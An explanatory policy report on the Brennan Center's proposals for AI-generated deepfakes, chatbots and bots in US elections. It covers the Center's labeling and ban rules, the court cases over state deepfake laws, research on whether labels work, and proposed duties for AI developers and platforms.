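# The Brennan Center's proposals on AI, deception and election security

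## What does the Brennan Center fear from AI in elections, and what did it ask the Senate to do?

The Brennan Center for Justice is a law and policy institute at New York University School of Law that works on voting rights, campaign finance, criminal justice and constitutional questions. It has published proposals on artificial intelligence and elections since 2023. At the front of *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* (2025), by Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues, the Center describes itself as nonpartisan and as part think tank, part advocacy group, fighting for its policies in Congress, the states and the courts. Its papers on AI argue for a position and are written by people who know election law well.

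States run American elections but leave most of the daily work to counties, cities and towns, which keep the voter rolls, hire poll workers and count ballots. Congress can set rules for federal elections, but no national body conducts the vote, and federal agencies mostly advise. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has helped local election offices secure their systems, and the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) issues voluntary standards for voting machines. The Center therefore addresses most of its proposals to Congress and the states together.

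In the fall of 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held a series of closed meetings called AI Insight Forums, where senators heard from executives, researchers and advocates before drafting legislation. The November 8 session covered elections and democracy. Lawrence Norden, then senior director of the Center's elections and government program, submitted a five-page statement. *AI Insight Forum* (Norden, 2023) sorts the dangers into five "arenas" and lists requests for each.

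### The five arenas

Norden began with the information that reaches voters. A deepfake is a realistic image, audio recording or video, made or altered with AI, that shows something that did not happen. People faked pictures long before AI, but AI made it cheap and fast. Shortly before Chicago's mayoral primary in February 2023, a video circulated in which the candidate Paul Vallas seemed to shrug off police killings, in words he never spoke. A fake recording also spread before an election in Slovakia, and Norden thought it had "possibly" skewed the result.

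Congress had mostly discussed pictures and sound, but Norden thought text could do similar damage. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that produce text and power chatbots, could write enough posts to make a false story trend, imitate an election office's website, or fill a fake local news site in minutes. Fake local news sites worried Norden most in counties with no newspaper left.

The possibility of deepfakes can also do harm, because it lets people dismiss genuine evidence as AI-made. The advantage they gain is called the liar's dividend. *How AI Puts Elections at Risk* (Panditharatne and Giansiracusa, 2023), the Center's first long analysis of the subject, gives an example from Gabon. The country's president spent months abroad for medical treatment in 2018, and the government released a video to prove that he was alive. Opponents called it a forgery. The video was probably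 real, but the accusation was plausible because a convincing fake was possible.

Norden's main request here was a law requiring campaigns, political action committees (PACs, groups that raise and spend money to influence elections) and other paid advertisers to label AI-made images, video and audio that show candidates or events in substantially misleading ways. Norden also asked for labels on some LLM output, such as a campaign chatbot's replies, and asked Congress to explore requiring watermarks, which are signals embedded in content that mark it as AI-generated.

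In election administration, the second area, AI can do harm without anyone intending it. Election offices had used machine learning for years to filter spam, manage lists and make a preliminary check of the signatures on mail ballots, and some had begun to let chatbots answer voters' questions. An understaffed office might buy a tool that gives voters a false polling rule, or that wrongly flags one group's signatures more often than another's, without the staff noticing. Norden argued that after the false claims about the 2020 election, public confidence was too low to withstand many such errors. The statement asked for federal standards and a certification process, so that officials could identify products that meet a baseline, and for audits of the products once they were in use.

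The security section focuses on how AI could help people impersonate others and carry out attacks on a larger scale. An election worker might give a password to a caller who sounds like a supervisor at a voting-machine company. Attackers could write malicious software faster, and more people could do it. Someone could also flood an office with public records requests that each appear to come from a different citizen, leaving staff no time to run the election. Norden asked for more money for election security, more technical help from CISA, and ways for offices to prove that a message is theirs, including government-verified social media accounts like those Germany had set up.

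The fourth fear was voter suppression. People have long tried to mislead Americans, especially Black and Latino voters, about when, where and how to vote. With AI they could fake a disaster at a polling place on Election Day, or use a chatbot that adjusts its falsehoods to each voter's replies. A less familiar danger is that AI could automate challenges to voter registrations. Some states let private citizens challenge other people's registrations, and in 2022 activist groups filed tens of thousands of challenges after combing through voter records. Software could match the rolls against databases scraped from the web and fill in the forms automatically. Such matching is unreliable because records contain typing errors and go out of date. In *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression*, the Brennan Center singled out Georgia, which had passed a law confirming that registered voters may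 file an unlimited number of challenges.

Norden proposed a federal deceptive practices law that would ban knowingly spreading false information about how, when and where to vote or register, with the intent to prevent or deter voting. He also said state legislatures should protect voters from frivolous challenges and limit the use of AI-assisted evidence in those challenges.

### Fake comments at the FCC

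The fifth arena was participatory democracy, meaning the ways citizens take part in government between elections. Federal agencies generally have to invite and consider public comments on proposed regulations. Norden relied on one case, from 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments.

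The data scientist Jeff Kao analyzed the comments. More than 17 million were duplicates or near-duplicates, many of them from ordinary letter-writing campaigns in which real people sign a prepared text. But Kao concluded that over a million comments for repeal were probably fake, as Fortune (2017) reported. He based this on their construction, which he compared to Mad Libs, according to Quartz. They used a fixed frame of sentences with interchangeable phrases in the gaps. With three options in each of eight gaps, a single sentence has 3⁸, or 6,561, versions, and every further sentence of this kind multiplies the total.

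Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, later reported the state's finding that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. An industry group, Broadband for America, had spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million of them, or about 50 cents each. Its contractors copied names and addresses they already held and claimed those people had agreed to join the campaign. One contractor used data stolen in a breach. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud.

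Norden's statement mentions only the fake comments that favored repeal. The attorney general found slightly more that opposed it. A 19-year-old in California submitted over 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality, and another 1.6 million came from a source that investigators could not identify. The episode therefore better illustrates how unreliable comment counts are than how a single industry can capture a regulator by fraud. It also happened five years before ChatGPT was released.

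Generative AI lowers the chance of detection. Panditharatne and Weiner noted in a November 2023 Center essay that regulators uncovered the scheme only because hundreds of thousands of comments were so alike. An LLM can word each comment differently. The study *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* found that comments written by a language model were indistinguishable from human ones.

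Norden asked Congress to change administrative and public records law so that agencies could disregard submissions "demonstrated" to have come through fraudulent use of bots or automated systems. The change was aimed at deception about how many people are behind the messages, so citizens who use AI to help draft a comment, or who join thousands of others in signing a form letter, would keep the right to have their views considered. Norden also wanted research into better CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from machines, and minimum standards of accuracy and fairness for agencies that use AI to summarize comments.

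"Demonstrated" is a hard standard to meet. If an agency can no longer recognize a bot by its prose, it has to show that the named person does not exist or never agreed to the comment. In the FCC case, the attorney general's findings came more than three years after the repeal. The 2025 agenda partly addresses this problem. It would let agencies set aside comments that impersonate someone or carry a false attribution, and it recommends channels that are harder to flood, such as town halls and surveys of people recruited by address. Its summary also lists comments "transmitted via bots", without Norden's qualification about deception. Read literally, that could include a comment that a person wrote and believes but told an AI agent to file.

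### Old threats, and the growth of the agenda

Norden closed by citing the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had said that AI would increase the speed, scale, scope and sophistication of threats to democracy. Norden inferred that the threats "may not be new" but would become more dangerous. The Center had taken this view from the start. Its newsletter of June 16, 2023, *New voter suppression laws in the states*, described AI as "magnifying existing threats".

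Many of the remedies would therefore be useful even without AI, such as a ban on lying about the date of an election, or better funding for election offices. A rule that covers only AI will also miss the same deception done by hand, so the Center's 2025 labeling proposal covers manipulated media, its wider category, which includes fakes made with ordinary editing software. Critics who think the old threats are the real ones can use the same premise to ask why AI should have a separate policy agenda.

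That agenda grew in stages. In June 2023 Panditharatne and Giansiracusa dealt mainly with disinformation. They argued that the training data of AI models already contains many election lies, because such lies recur from one cycle to the next. Russia's operation against the 2016 election employed hundreds of people on more than a million dollars a month, and they argued that AI would let a similar campaign run with a fraction of the staff. They offered a range of proposals for debate: a lead federal agency, better detection tools, filters in AI products, watermarks, limits on the most harmful content, and even a requirement that companies prove their products safe before release. Norden's statement five months later extended the analysis to the other arenas and turned many of these proposals into requests to Congress.

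Panditharatne and colleagues published the full agenda in February 2025, with eight chapters of recommendations. They added proposals to make AI developers legally liable for failing to take reasonable care to protect voters from certain foreseeable harms, and new privacy rules to keep personal data from people who would use it to manipulate or intimidate voters. For the 60 days before an election, they proposed a ban on deepfakes with strong potential to suppress votes. They also proposed a system for reporting AI-related harms in election offices. Norden had praised President Biden's executive order on AI as a first step toward standards, but President Trump repealed it on January 20, 2025. Panditharatne and colleagues now addressed the states as well, telling them to expect a major role.

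### The test of 2024

The best-known American case came ten weeks after the Insight Forum. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary of January 23, 2024, thousands of Democrats received a call in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's said, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." Steven Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician in New Orleans $150 to make the recording. Kramer testified that he aimed to warn the country about AI.

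This was close to what Norden had described, a robocall that used a cloned voice to spread a falsehood about voting. Kramer denied that the call had suppressed turnout and pointed out, as Fortune (2024) reported, that Biden won easily as a write-in candidate. Biden's win is weak evidence, since a candidate can win easily and still lose some voters to a trick, but nobody has shown that the call kept a significant number of people at home.

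In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. According to Ramer, in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, the defense argued that the suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll that the national party had not sanctioned, and that Biden was not a declared candidate. The FCC had more success against Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls and agreed to pay $1 million. Kramer said he would not pay the agency's separate $6 million fine.

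Panditharatne and colleagues looked back at the whole year and asked whether the fears and promises had been overhyped. They answered "Yes and no". The worst cases had not occurred, and they thought it a stretch to say that AI had transformed the elections. But foreign governments had used it to fill copycat news sites, campaigns had used it to make misleading advertisements, and activists had used it in voter suppression efforts. Before the vote, the Atlantic Council (2024) had similarly concluded that few deepfakes had the impact observers dreaded and that audiences treated most of them as memes.

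Simon and Altay (2025) went further in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argued that commentators had overestimated AI's influence on elections and misunderstood how persuasion works. A falsehood has to reach people before it can affect them, and attention is scarce. People who consume false stories mostly seek them out, so a larger supply changes little, and a crude fake or a photograph with a false caption serves them as well as a deepfake. People also judge a claim by its source, and better image quality does not make an unknown account trustworthy. Even professional campaigns barely persuade voters, and the essay cites a review of 40 field experiments that estimated the average effect of campaign contact and advertising in US general elections at zero.

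Simon and Altay also cite figures from 2024. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers examined on its platforms during that year's elections, and the News Literacy Project found AI in about 6 percent of its American examples. On Slovakia, they cite research that attributes the result to distrust of institutions and pro-Russian feeling that existed before the recording. They concede that the data are thin, but they think the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects, but not subtle ones. Their larger complaint is that alarm about AI draws attention away from voter disenfranchisement and the intimidation of election officials.

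This is a strong argument about persuasion, and it considerably weakens the concern about the first of Norden's arenas, but it applies much less to the others. A stolen password, a faulty signature check or ten thousand automated voter challenges can do damage without changing anyone's political opinions. So can a wrong election date, even if a voter believes it for only a day. Simon and Altay's list of neglected threats also overlaps heavily with the "underlying threats" that Norden had asked Congress to address, including voter suppression and attacks on election workers.

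The Center's reason for acting anyway is timing. Panditharatne and colleagues saw 2024 as a pilot because the technology was new and few organizations had yet built it into their work. They expected both attackers and defenders to do so within a few years. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, likewise warned against mistaking the quiet of 2024 for stability. Norden added a harm that does not show up in vote totals, telling Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation, some of it connected with AI.

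By September 2026 the Center had newer material on foreign governments. Tisler (2026), in *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, used threat reports from technology firms and independent monitors to describe how adversaries are changing tactics. A few weeks later Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reported that US adversaries had been using tools such as ChatGPT and Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns, though it was not clear that they were then using those methods to target the midterms. Such reports are good evidence of effort but provide little evidence of results. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, likewise wrote that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion remains in question.

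One episode from that fall complicates Simon and Altay's point about sources. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee, James Talarico, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* linked the video to Russia and reported that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its falsehoods. A search company's reputation can make a false claim more credible than it would be coming from an anonymous account.

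## Which political deepfakes would it label or ban, and will the courts allow it?

The Brennan Center recommends labels for most political deepfakes and bans for a few. Weiner and Norden worked out what a law could constitutionally cover in *Regulating AI Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Political Arena* (2023), and Panditharatne and colleagues turned that analysis into recommendations in the 2025 agenda. The Center designed its rules mainly for people whom American courts can reach, such as candidates, parties and PACs. An American labeling law would therefore have done little against the Talarico video if its makers were in Russia.

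### The labeling rule

Under the 2025 version, a campaign would have to label any artificially generated or substantially modified image, video or recording that would leave a reasonable person with a "significantly different understanding" of the speech or events it shows. The test is deliberately narrow because, Panditharatne and colleagues argue, notices would become meaningless if nearly every advertisement carried one. Weiner and Norden would likewise exclude artificial backgrounds and changes to a person's appearance, even nasty ones, because limits on those would be harder to defend in court.

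The proposed rule would cover sound as well as pictures. Meta's policy on manipulated media once applied only to video, so it didn't cover the fake Slovak audio recordings. The rule would also cover media manipulated without AI, as in 2020, when Biden's campaign spliced footage so that Trump seemed to call the coronavirus a hoax, and a Trump advertisement altered three photographs to show Biden "alone" and "hiding". It would also apply to fakes that don't show a candidate, such as a fake explosion or riot, because these can mislead voters too.

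Panditharatne and colleagues suggest a short notice, "This video has been manipulated", with "image" or "audio" replacing "video" as needed. Its placement also matters. Some of the fake clips in Slovakia included a notice that they were AI-generated, but only 15 seconds into a 20-second recording.

To decide who must comply, the Center borrowed from campaign finance law, which already makes political advertisers disclose who they are. As in Norden's statement, the duty falls on campaigns, PACs and others who pay for messages that plainly target voters. The rules would cover influencers when a campaign pays them. Weiner and Norden also saw a case for covering some fakes that campaigns spread without paying, for example over WhatsApp. Both papers express caution about rules for ordinary people who post about politics, because courts are more likely to strike those down.

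News organizations would be exempt, since they sometimes need to show a deepfake to report on it. The Center has become less definite about satire. In 2023 Weiner and Norden wanted every new rule to have a clear exception for parody, but the 2025 agenda says only that there "could be a case" for exempting certain kinds. The treatment of satire and parody has been a central issue in much of the litigation.

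### Chatbots and social media bots

The labeling rule for deepfakes does not cover text, so the agenda has a separate rule for chatbots and social media bots. Campaigns, PACs and other core participants in elections would have to label any program that holds a continuing conversation with voters, in writing or speech. They would also have to label automated social media accounts that pose as humans, including accounts that only "like" posts or leave short comments. If such an account shares material substantially written by AI, the campaign would have to disclose that as well. A speech that a candidate's staff drafted with ChatGPT would need no label.

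Panditharatne and colleagues worried that a chatbot would tell voters falsehoods or make promises that do not match the candidate's platform. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) later described campaign bots that could imitate a candidate and text thousands of potential voters at once. The bots also recorded what each voter wanted, and campaigns used the answers to shape later messages. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) found campaigns experimenting with the technique to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. Two days after the midterms, the Center published Bayar's *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (2026), which repeated the warning about false information and about promises the campaign may not endorse.

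With a label, voters know that a machine is answering them, but its answers may still be false, and the label doesn't show what the campaign will do with their replies.

### The prohibitions

The Center recommends bans, rather than labels alone, for content that is especially harmful and has almost no value as speech. It argues that some viewers will not notice labels, people can edit them out, and regulators will struggle to check online advertisements that only a small, selected audience sees.

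The proposals start with the kind of deceptive practices law that Norden had requested. The Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act, a bill in Congress, would ban deliberate lies of this sort in the 60 days before a federal election. The bill went to committee in 2021 and had not received a vote by February 2025. Kansas, Minnesota and Virginia have similar laws.

Such laws can miss a convincing picture. Virginia's, for example, covers false information about the date, time and place of an election, a voter's precinct or registration status, and the location of certain offices. A fabricated video of a flooded polling station may contain no false statement about any of these. Panditharatne and colleagues therefore proposed an additional ban on digitally made or altered images, audio and video that falsely show one of the following:

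- damage to voting machines, ballots, drop boxes or other equipment, or something that prevents people from using them
- an emergency or obstacle that keeps people from reaching or using a polling place
- an election worker stopping or hindering someone from voting

Within the same 60-day window, the ban would apply only to people who distribute the fake knowingly and with intent to keep someone from voting. Affected voters, groups that assist voters, and federal and state authorities could sue. If election officials could not adequately correct the falsehood in time, attorneys general would have to correct it.

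The Center is more tentative about fakes that discredit the result, such as a video of poll workers shredding ballots. Weiner and Norden called the case for a ban "strong", but the agenda asks lawmakers only to "consider" narrow prohibitions on content intended to cast false doubt on an election's legitimacy. The main ban would cover a fake of an election worker hindering a voter, but not one of a worker miscounting votes.

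### Four fakes in one campaign

Suppose a PAC pays to circulate four items in the last month of a Senate race.

Under the Brennan Center's proposals, a PAC could darken an opposing candidate's face in a photograph and deepen the lines around the eyes without labeling the picture, because the candidate really did what it shows. If the PAC added a gangster shaking the candidate's hand, it would have to label the picture, whether it used AI or Photoshop.

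A satirical video might use a copy of a candidate's voice to boast of never having read a bill. If the joke is obvious, the video misleads no reasonable viewer and needs no label. If it could fool people, whether it needs a label depends on how the legislature words its exemption for satire. The rule would not cover a comedian who posted the same video without payment.

The PAC also releases a "leaked" recording in which the candidate admits to taking bribes. This is probably the most damaging of the four. The Center's 2025 proposals would require the PAC to label the recording but would let it run the labeled version the night before the election, though the candidate could still sue for defamation. Weiner and Norden had seen a strong case for banning some deepfakes of candidates spread by their opponents, but the agenda does not repeat that suggestion.

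Finally, the PAC posts a fabricated video of a fire at a polling place. If it does so to keep people at home, it breaks the proposed ban, even if the video is labeled as fake. An unpaid individual who did the same would also break the ban. But a neighbor who believed the video and forwarded it would not, and neither would a prankster who only wanted attention. The intent requirement protects people who make honest mistakes, but it also makes some harmful conduct hard to punish.

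### Why the Center expects labels to survive

The First Amendment protects a good deal of false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to treat false speech in general as something the government may punish. When a law singles out speech for its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest, is narrowly tailored to it, and restricts no more speech than necessary.

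Courts have usually applied an easier test to disclosure rules. The Supreme Court has upheld many requirements that political advertisers identify themselves and their donors, reasoning that voters need information and that disclosure does not "prevent anyone from speaking". Weiner and Norden argued that a notice saying a video is fake serves the same interest as a notice saying who paid for it. Their argument is sound as far as the analogy holds, but a court may find a notice of manipulation more intrusive because it comments on the message itself, which a sponsor's name does not.

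### California, Hawaii, Montana and Minnesota

The leading case began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr. Reagan, posted a parody advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice and had her call herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it, and his post drew over 100 million views. California Governor Gavin Newsom said such a video should be illegal and in September signed AB 2839, a law against materially deceptive election content. Kohls sued the same day.

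AB 2839 was far broader than anything the Center had proposed. It applied to anyone, paid or unpaid, from 120 days before an election and in some cases until 60 days after it. It covered content "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's electoral prospects, and anyone who received such content could sue. Satirists were safe only if they added a label in type as large as the largest text on the screen, which Kohls's lawyers said would not fit on the videos.

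Judge John Mendez blocked the law in October 2024, calling most of it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", the Associated Press (2024) reported. But he left room for the Center's approach, writing in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) that labeling requirements, "if narrowly tailored enough, could pass constitutional muster." California also kept a separate law that requires candidates and PACs to disclose AI in their advertisements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). That law is much closer to the Center's model.

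Mendez's final judgment of August 2025 was less encouraging. He struck down the whole law, found it vague, and held that forcing a label onto parody would "kill the joke", according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history by Kohls's own lawyers. California appealed in September 2025, and the challengers answered in March 2026. The Institute says their brief defends the ruling against a companion law that made platforms remove deceptive content. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, and TechFreedom also asked the appeals court to affirm in their *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026).

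Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's political deepfake law in January 2026. The law punished people who recklessly distributed deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted, and it applied from February to November of every election year. A disclaimer protected distributors, but it had to stay on screen for the whole video, in the largest type used, and cite any original footage. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reproduces much of the reasoning. Park held that the state could answer fakes with facts or teach people to spot them, and had not shown that its existing laws were inadequate. Those laws already banned knowing falsehoods about the time, date, place or means of voting. No one asked the court to rule on that ban, but the challengers were willing to point to it, which is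 mildly good news for the Center's deceptive practices bill.

The Montana case is harder for the Center to set aside. A 2025 state law restricted deceptive AI content only in the 60 days before an election. Its civil-suit provision, *Injunctive and civil relief* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025), lets the wronged candidate or that candidate's party sue, but not every viewer. The case concerned campaign mail from a political committee run by Dan Bartel, a former legislator. Two lawmakers in Republican primaries complained of mailers that showed them waving a pride flag and wearing a pronoun button, Drew reported in *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*. Judge Susan Watters ruled for the committee in September 2026, Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

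The Center's rule would seem to cover those mailers, because a political committee paid for them and they showed people doing something they had not done. Only an exemption for satire could have spared the committee from labeling them, and Montana's regulator eventually decided that they were satire.

Minnesota's law, which remains in force, makes it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days of an election or nominating convention, knowing it is fake and intending to hurt a candidate's reputation or influence the result. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the law because a state legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). In a separate suit by Musk's company X, a judge dismissed a claim that federal law on platform liability overrides the ban, but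 did not address X's First Amendment claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. The ban has so far survived on procedural grounds, so these rulings give little indication of whether it is constitutional.

The Center was right that broad bans would fail, but its prediction about labels has had less support. Judges still applied strict scrutiny to laws in California and Hawaii that allowed labeled deepfakes. The Center can answer that those laws covered ordinary speakers and required oversized notices, and that Judge Mendez expressly left room for narrower ones. But its best evidence is one sentence in a preliminary ruling, and a court in Montana has since ruled against a law aimed at short periods before elections.

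### The free-speech objection

The critics' best argument against these laws is that they give officials, many of them elected, the power to judge attacks on politicians. Critics can accept that deepfakes can mislead and still make this argument. Defamation law already covers damaging lies about a person, with safeguards that courts developed over decades, and opponents can reply to deceptive content that isn't defamatory. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, called the Hawaii decision a victory for satire over an overly broad response.

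Weiner and Norden anticipated part of this, noting that a deepfake is false by definition, so regulating it takes less judgment than regulating other misleading claims. But the Montana regulator had to decide whether the picture was a joke, not whether the lawmakers had really waved the flag. Bartel's group sued in May 2026, and the commissioner did not announce that the complaints would be dismissed until the eve of an August hearing, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). A speaker can therefore spend the campaign under threat of a penalty even if they eventually win the dispute.

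The argument is weaker against the ban on deepfakes of voting obstacles. Mendez relied on Justice Louis Brandeis's statement that the remedy for falsehood is more speech "if there be time" to expose it. A voter who turns back from a polling place because of a deepfake of a fire may not learn the truth until the polls have closed. Officials can also check whether a building is burning without judging anyone's politics. Temple Law School's *Synthetic Media* notes that both the Brennan Center and FIRE call for narrowly tailored laws, and they probably have the best chance of agreeing on this ban.

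### How many states have such laws?

FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* counted 21 states that had not restricted AI in campaign materials, so 29 had. Most of the 29 require only a label on fake depictions of candidates, often just in the last 60 or 90 days before an election. Many of these laws also apply only to fakes intended to harm a candidate. The Center would instead base labeling on what a reasonable viewer would believe, so its rule would cover flattering fakes as well as hostile ones.

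The federal government has tried to override state AI laws in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But private plaintiffs brought all the election cases described here.

### Do labels work?

In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee released an 85-second video in which a computer-generated James Talarico read old social media posts and added approving remarks, including "So true", according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). Critics called the video's "AI GENERATED" label easy to miss, International Business Times UK reported in *Republicans Release AI Deepfake of James Talarico*. The Center's call for clearly visible labels addresses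 that complaint, but experiments suggest that people can read a label, believe it, and still be swayed.

Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The message was labeled as written by an AI model for some participants, labeled as written by a human expert for others, and unlabeled for the rest. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on persuasion, judgments of accuracy, or willingness to share the message. The finding is relevant mainly to chatbots and other text. Readers had no strong reason to discount an argument because of who wrote it, since its quality doesn't depend on the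 author.

A fake confession is different, because a confession is evidence of guilt only if it is real. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments in which a total of several hundred people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Warnings did not remove the video's influence. Even participants who believed the video was fake often relied on it when they judged the person's guilt. The people in the videos were not politicians in a real race, about whom voters would already have opinions. Still, the result weakens the case for the Center's decision to leave fake confessions to labels, since its stated reasons for going beyond labels concern viewers who miss them or never see them.

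Fortune reported in October 2026 that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had by October 11 found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70 percent of them did not disclose the use of AI. Nieman Lab reported in November that political groups had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024.

Many of those 154 videos would probably not violate the rule the Center wants. Campaigns used AI for everything from substitutes for stock footage to invented speeches. The Center's test would require a label on a fabricated monologue but not on an AI-generated sunrise over a wheat field. Most of the spending total paid for the kind of advertising the Center wants to regulate, but the figure does not separate ads that misrepresented events from ads that only used AI to save the cost of a film crew. To count the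 ads the rule would have covered, researchers would have to judge each one by what it led viewers to believe had happened.

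## What would it require of AI companies and online platforms?

Labeling rules for campaigns do little about anonymous or foreign accounts, so the Brennan Center also wants to place duties on the companies that make AI tools and the platforms that carry their output. Some of its proposals would require companies to mark AI content when their tools create it. Others would require companies to publish what they know about election misuse, or make them liable in court for harm they could have prevented.

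### Watermarks and provenance data

A watermark is part of the content itself. It can be visible, like a logo in the corner of a video, or hidden. To hide one in a picture, a generator makes tiny changes to many pixels in a pattern set by a secret key. A detector with the key then looks for the pattern.

Suppose the detector makes 256 yes-or-no checks. An unmarked photograph will match about 128 of them by chance, and the odds of its matching 176 or more are about one in a billion, so a detector with a threshold of 176 will almost never flag a genuine photograph. A marked picture should match nearly all 256, so it can lose some matches to cropping or compression and still be flagged. But if heavy editing makes 40 percent of the checks come out wrong, the score falls to about 154 and the detector misses the fake.

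Provenance data is a record attached to a file that shows which tool made the content and how it was changed. The maker signs the record cryptographically so that later tampering can be detected. Many companies use a format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and the same technique can authenticate genuine messages from election offices. However, the record is easily lost. A screenshot, for example, copies the picture without it. A missing record does not prove that a picture is fake, because most genuine photographs have none either.

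Both methods can also make genuine content look fake, which feeds the liar's dividend. A politician's supporters could run an embarrassing but genuine photograph through an AI editing tool, then point to the resulting mark as proof that the photograph is fake.

### From "explore" to a mandate

In 2023 Norden asked Congress only to explore mandatory watermarking. By February 2025 Panditharatne and colleagues wanted a mandate that would also cover people who use the technology after its developer releases it. If the mandate covered only developers, later users could lawfully remove the watermarks. Developers would also have to disclose which of their content carries "maximally indelible" watermarks and provenance data, and tell the public where to find the software that reads them.

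The Center concedes that open-weight models limit what a law requiring AI companies to mark generated images can do. A company that runs a model on its own servers can mark each image before the user receives it. But anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately, and remove its safeguards, including the code that adds the mark. A mandate would still reach a business that sells unmarked images, but it would do little about a propagandist working alone.

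Major platforms that keep public files on the political ads they sell would have to record in those files which ads contain manipulated media. They would also have to use state-of-the-art tools to find and label some of the other AI-made political content on their sites. This would extend labeling beyond the paid advertisers that the campaign rules cover.

Panditharatne and colleagues also propose transparency rules, including quarterly reports. They want figures on the volume of political deepfakes that each tool produces or each platform carries, and on blocked attempts to produce election misinformation in bulk. Developers would have to disclose what kinds of election questions their chatbots refuse and where the chatbots send users instead. They would also publish any caps on how often one user can call a tool, since caps hinder bot networks. Companies would report how many people work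 on election integrity, including how many US staff speak languages such as Spanish, Hindi and Tagalog. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure from developers, but Panditharatne and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover blocked election questions or the amount of deceptive content their tools generate.

The Brennan Center expects courts to accept such rules. An appeals court had temporarily blocked parts of a California transparency law, but in the 2024 *NetChoice* cases a majority of the Supreme Court indicated that it would apply a relaxed test when a law makes platforms disclose "factual and uncontroversial" information about their services. A usage cap plainly fits that description. A count of political deepfakes fits less well, because someone at the company has to decide which videos are deceptive, the kind of judgment that caused legal problems for the state deepfake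 laws.

Developers would also have to disclose the sources of their training data, including data used to customize a model for a particular purpose. Panditharatne and colleagues connect this requirement to the risk of false messages tailored to individual voters. The connection is loose, because a list of sources could show that a company had trained a model on voter files but would show little about what users can make the model do.

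### Who pays when a chatbot is wrong?

Section 230, a 1996 law, generally shields online platforms from liability for what users post, but it does not clearly cover text that a company's own model generates. Panditharatne and colleagues ask Congress to "explore clarifying" that the shield does not protect developers and deployers of generative AI.

Removing the shield would not by itself make anyone liable, because a plaintiff would still need a law that the company had broken. The Center therefore wants legislatures to require AI developers to take reasonable care to prevent certain foreseeable harms to voters and elections. If a chatbot gave the wrong closing time for the polls and a voter arrived too late, the voter could argue that a careful company would have referred them to the election office's website. The company might answer that it had told users to check the chatbot's answers.

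A fake picture of ballot fraud is a much harder case because one person asks for it, another posts it, and the harm may be a loss of trust among millions of people, none of whom can show much injury.

### The promises made in Munich

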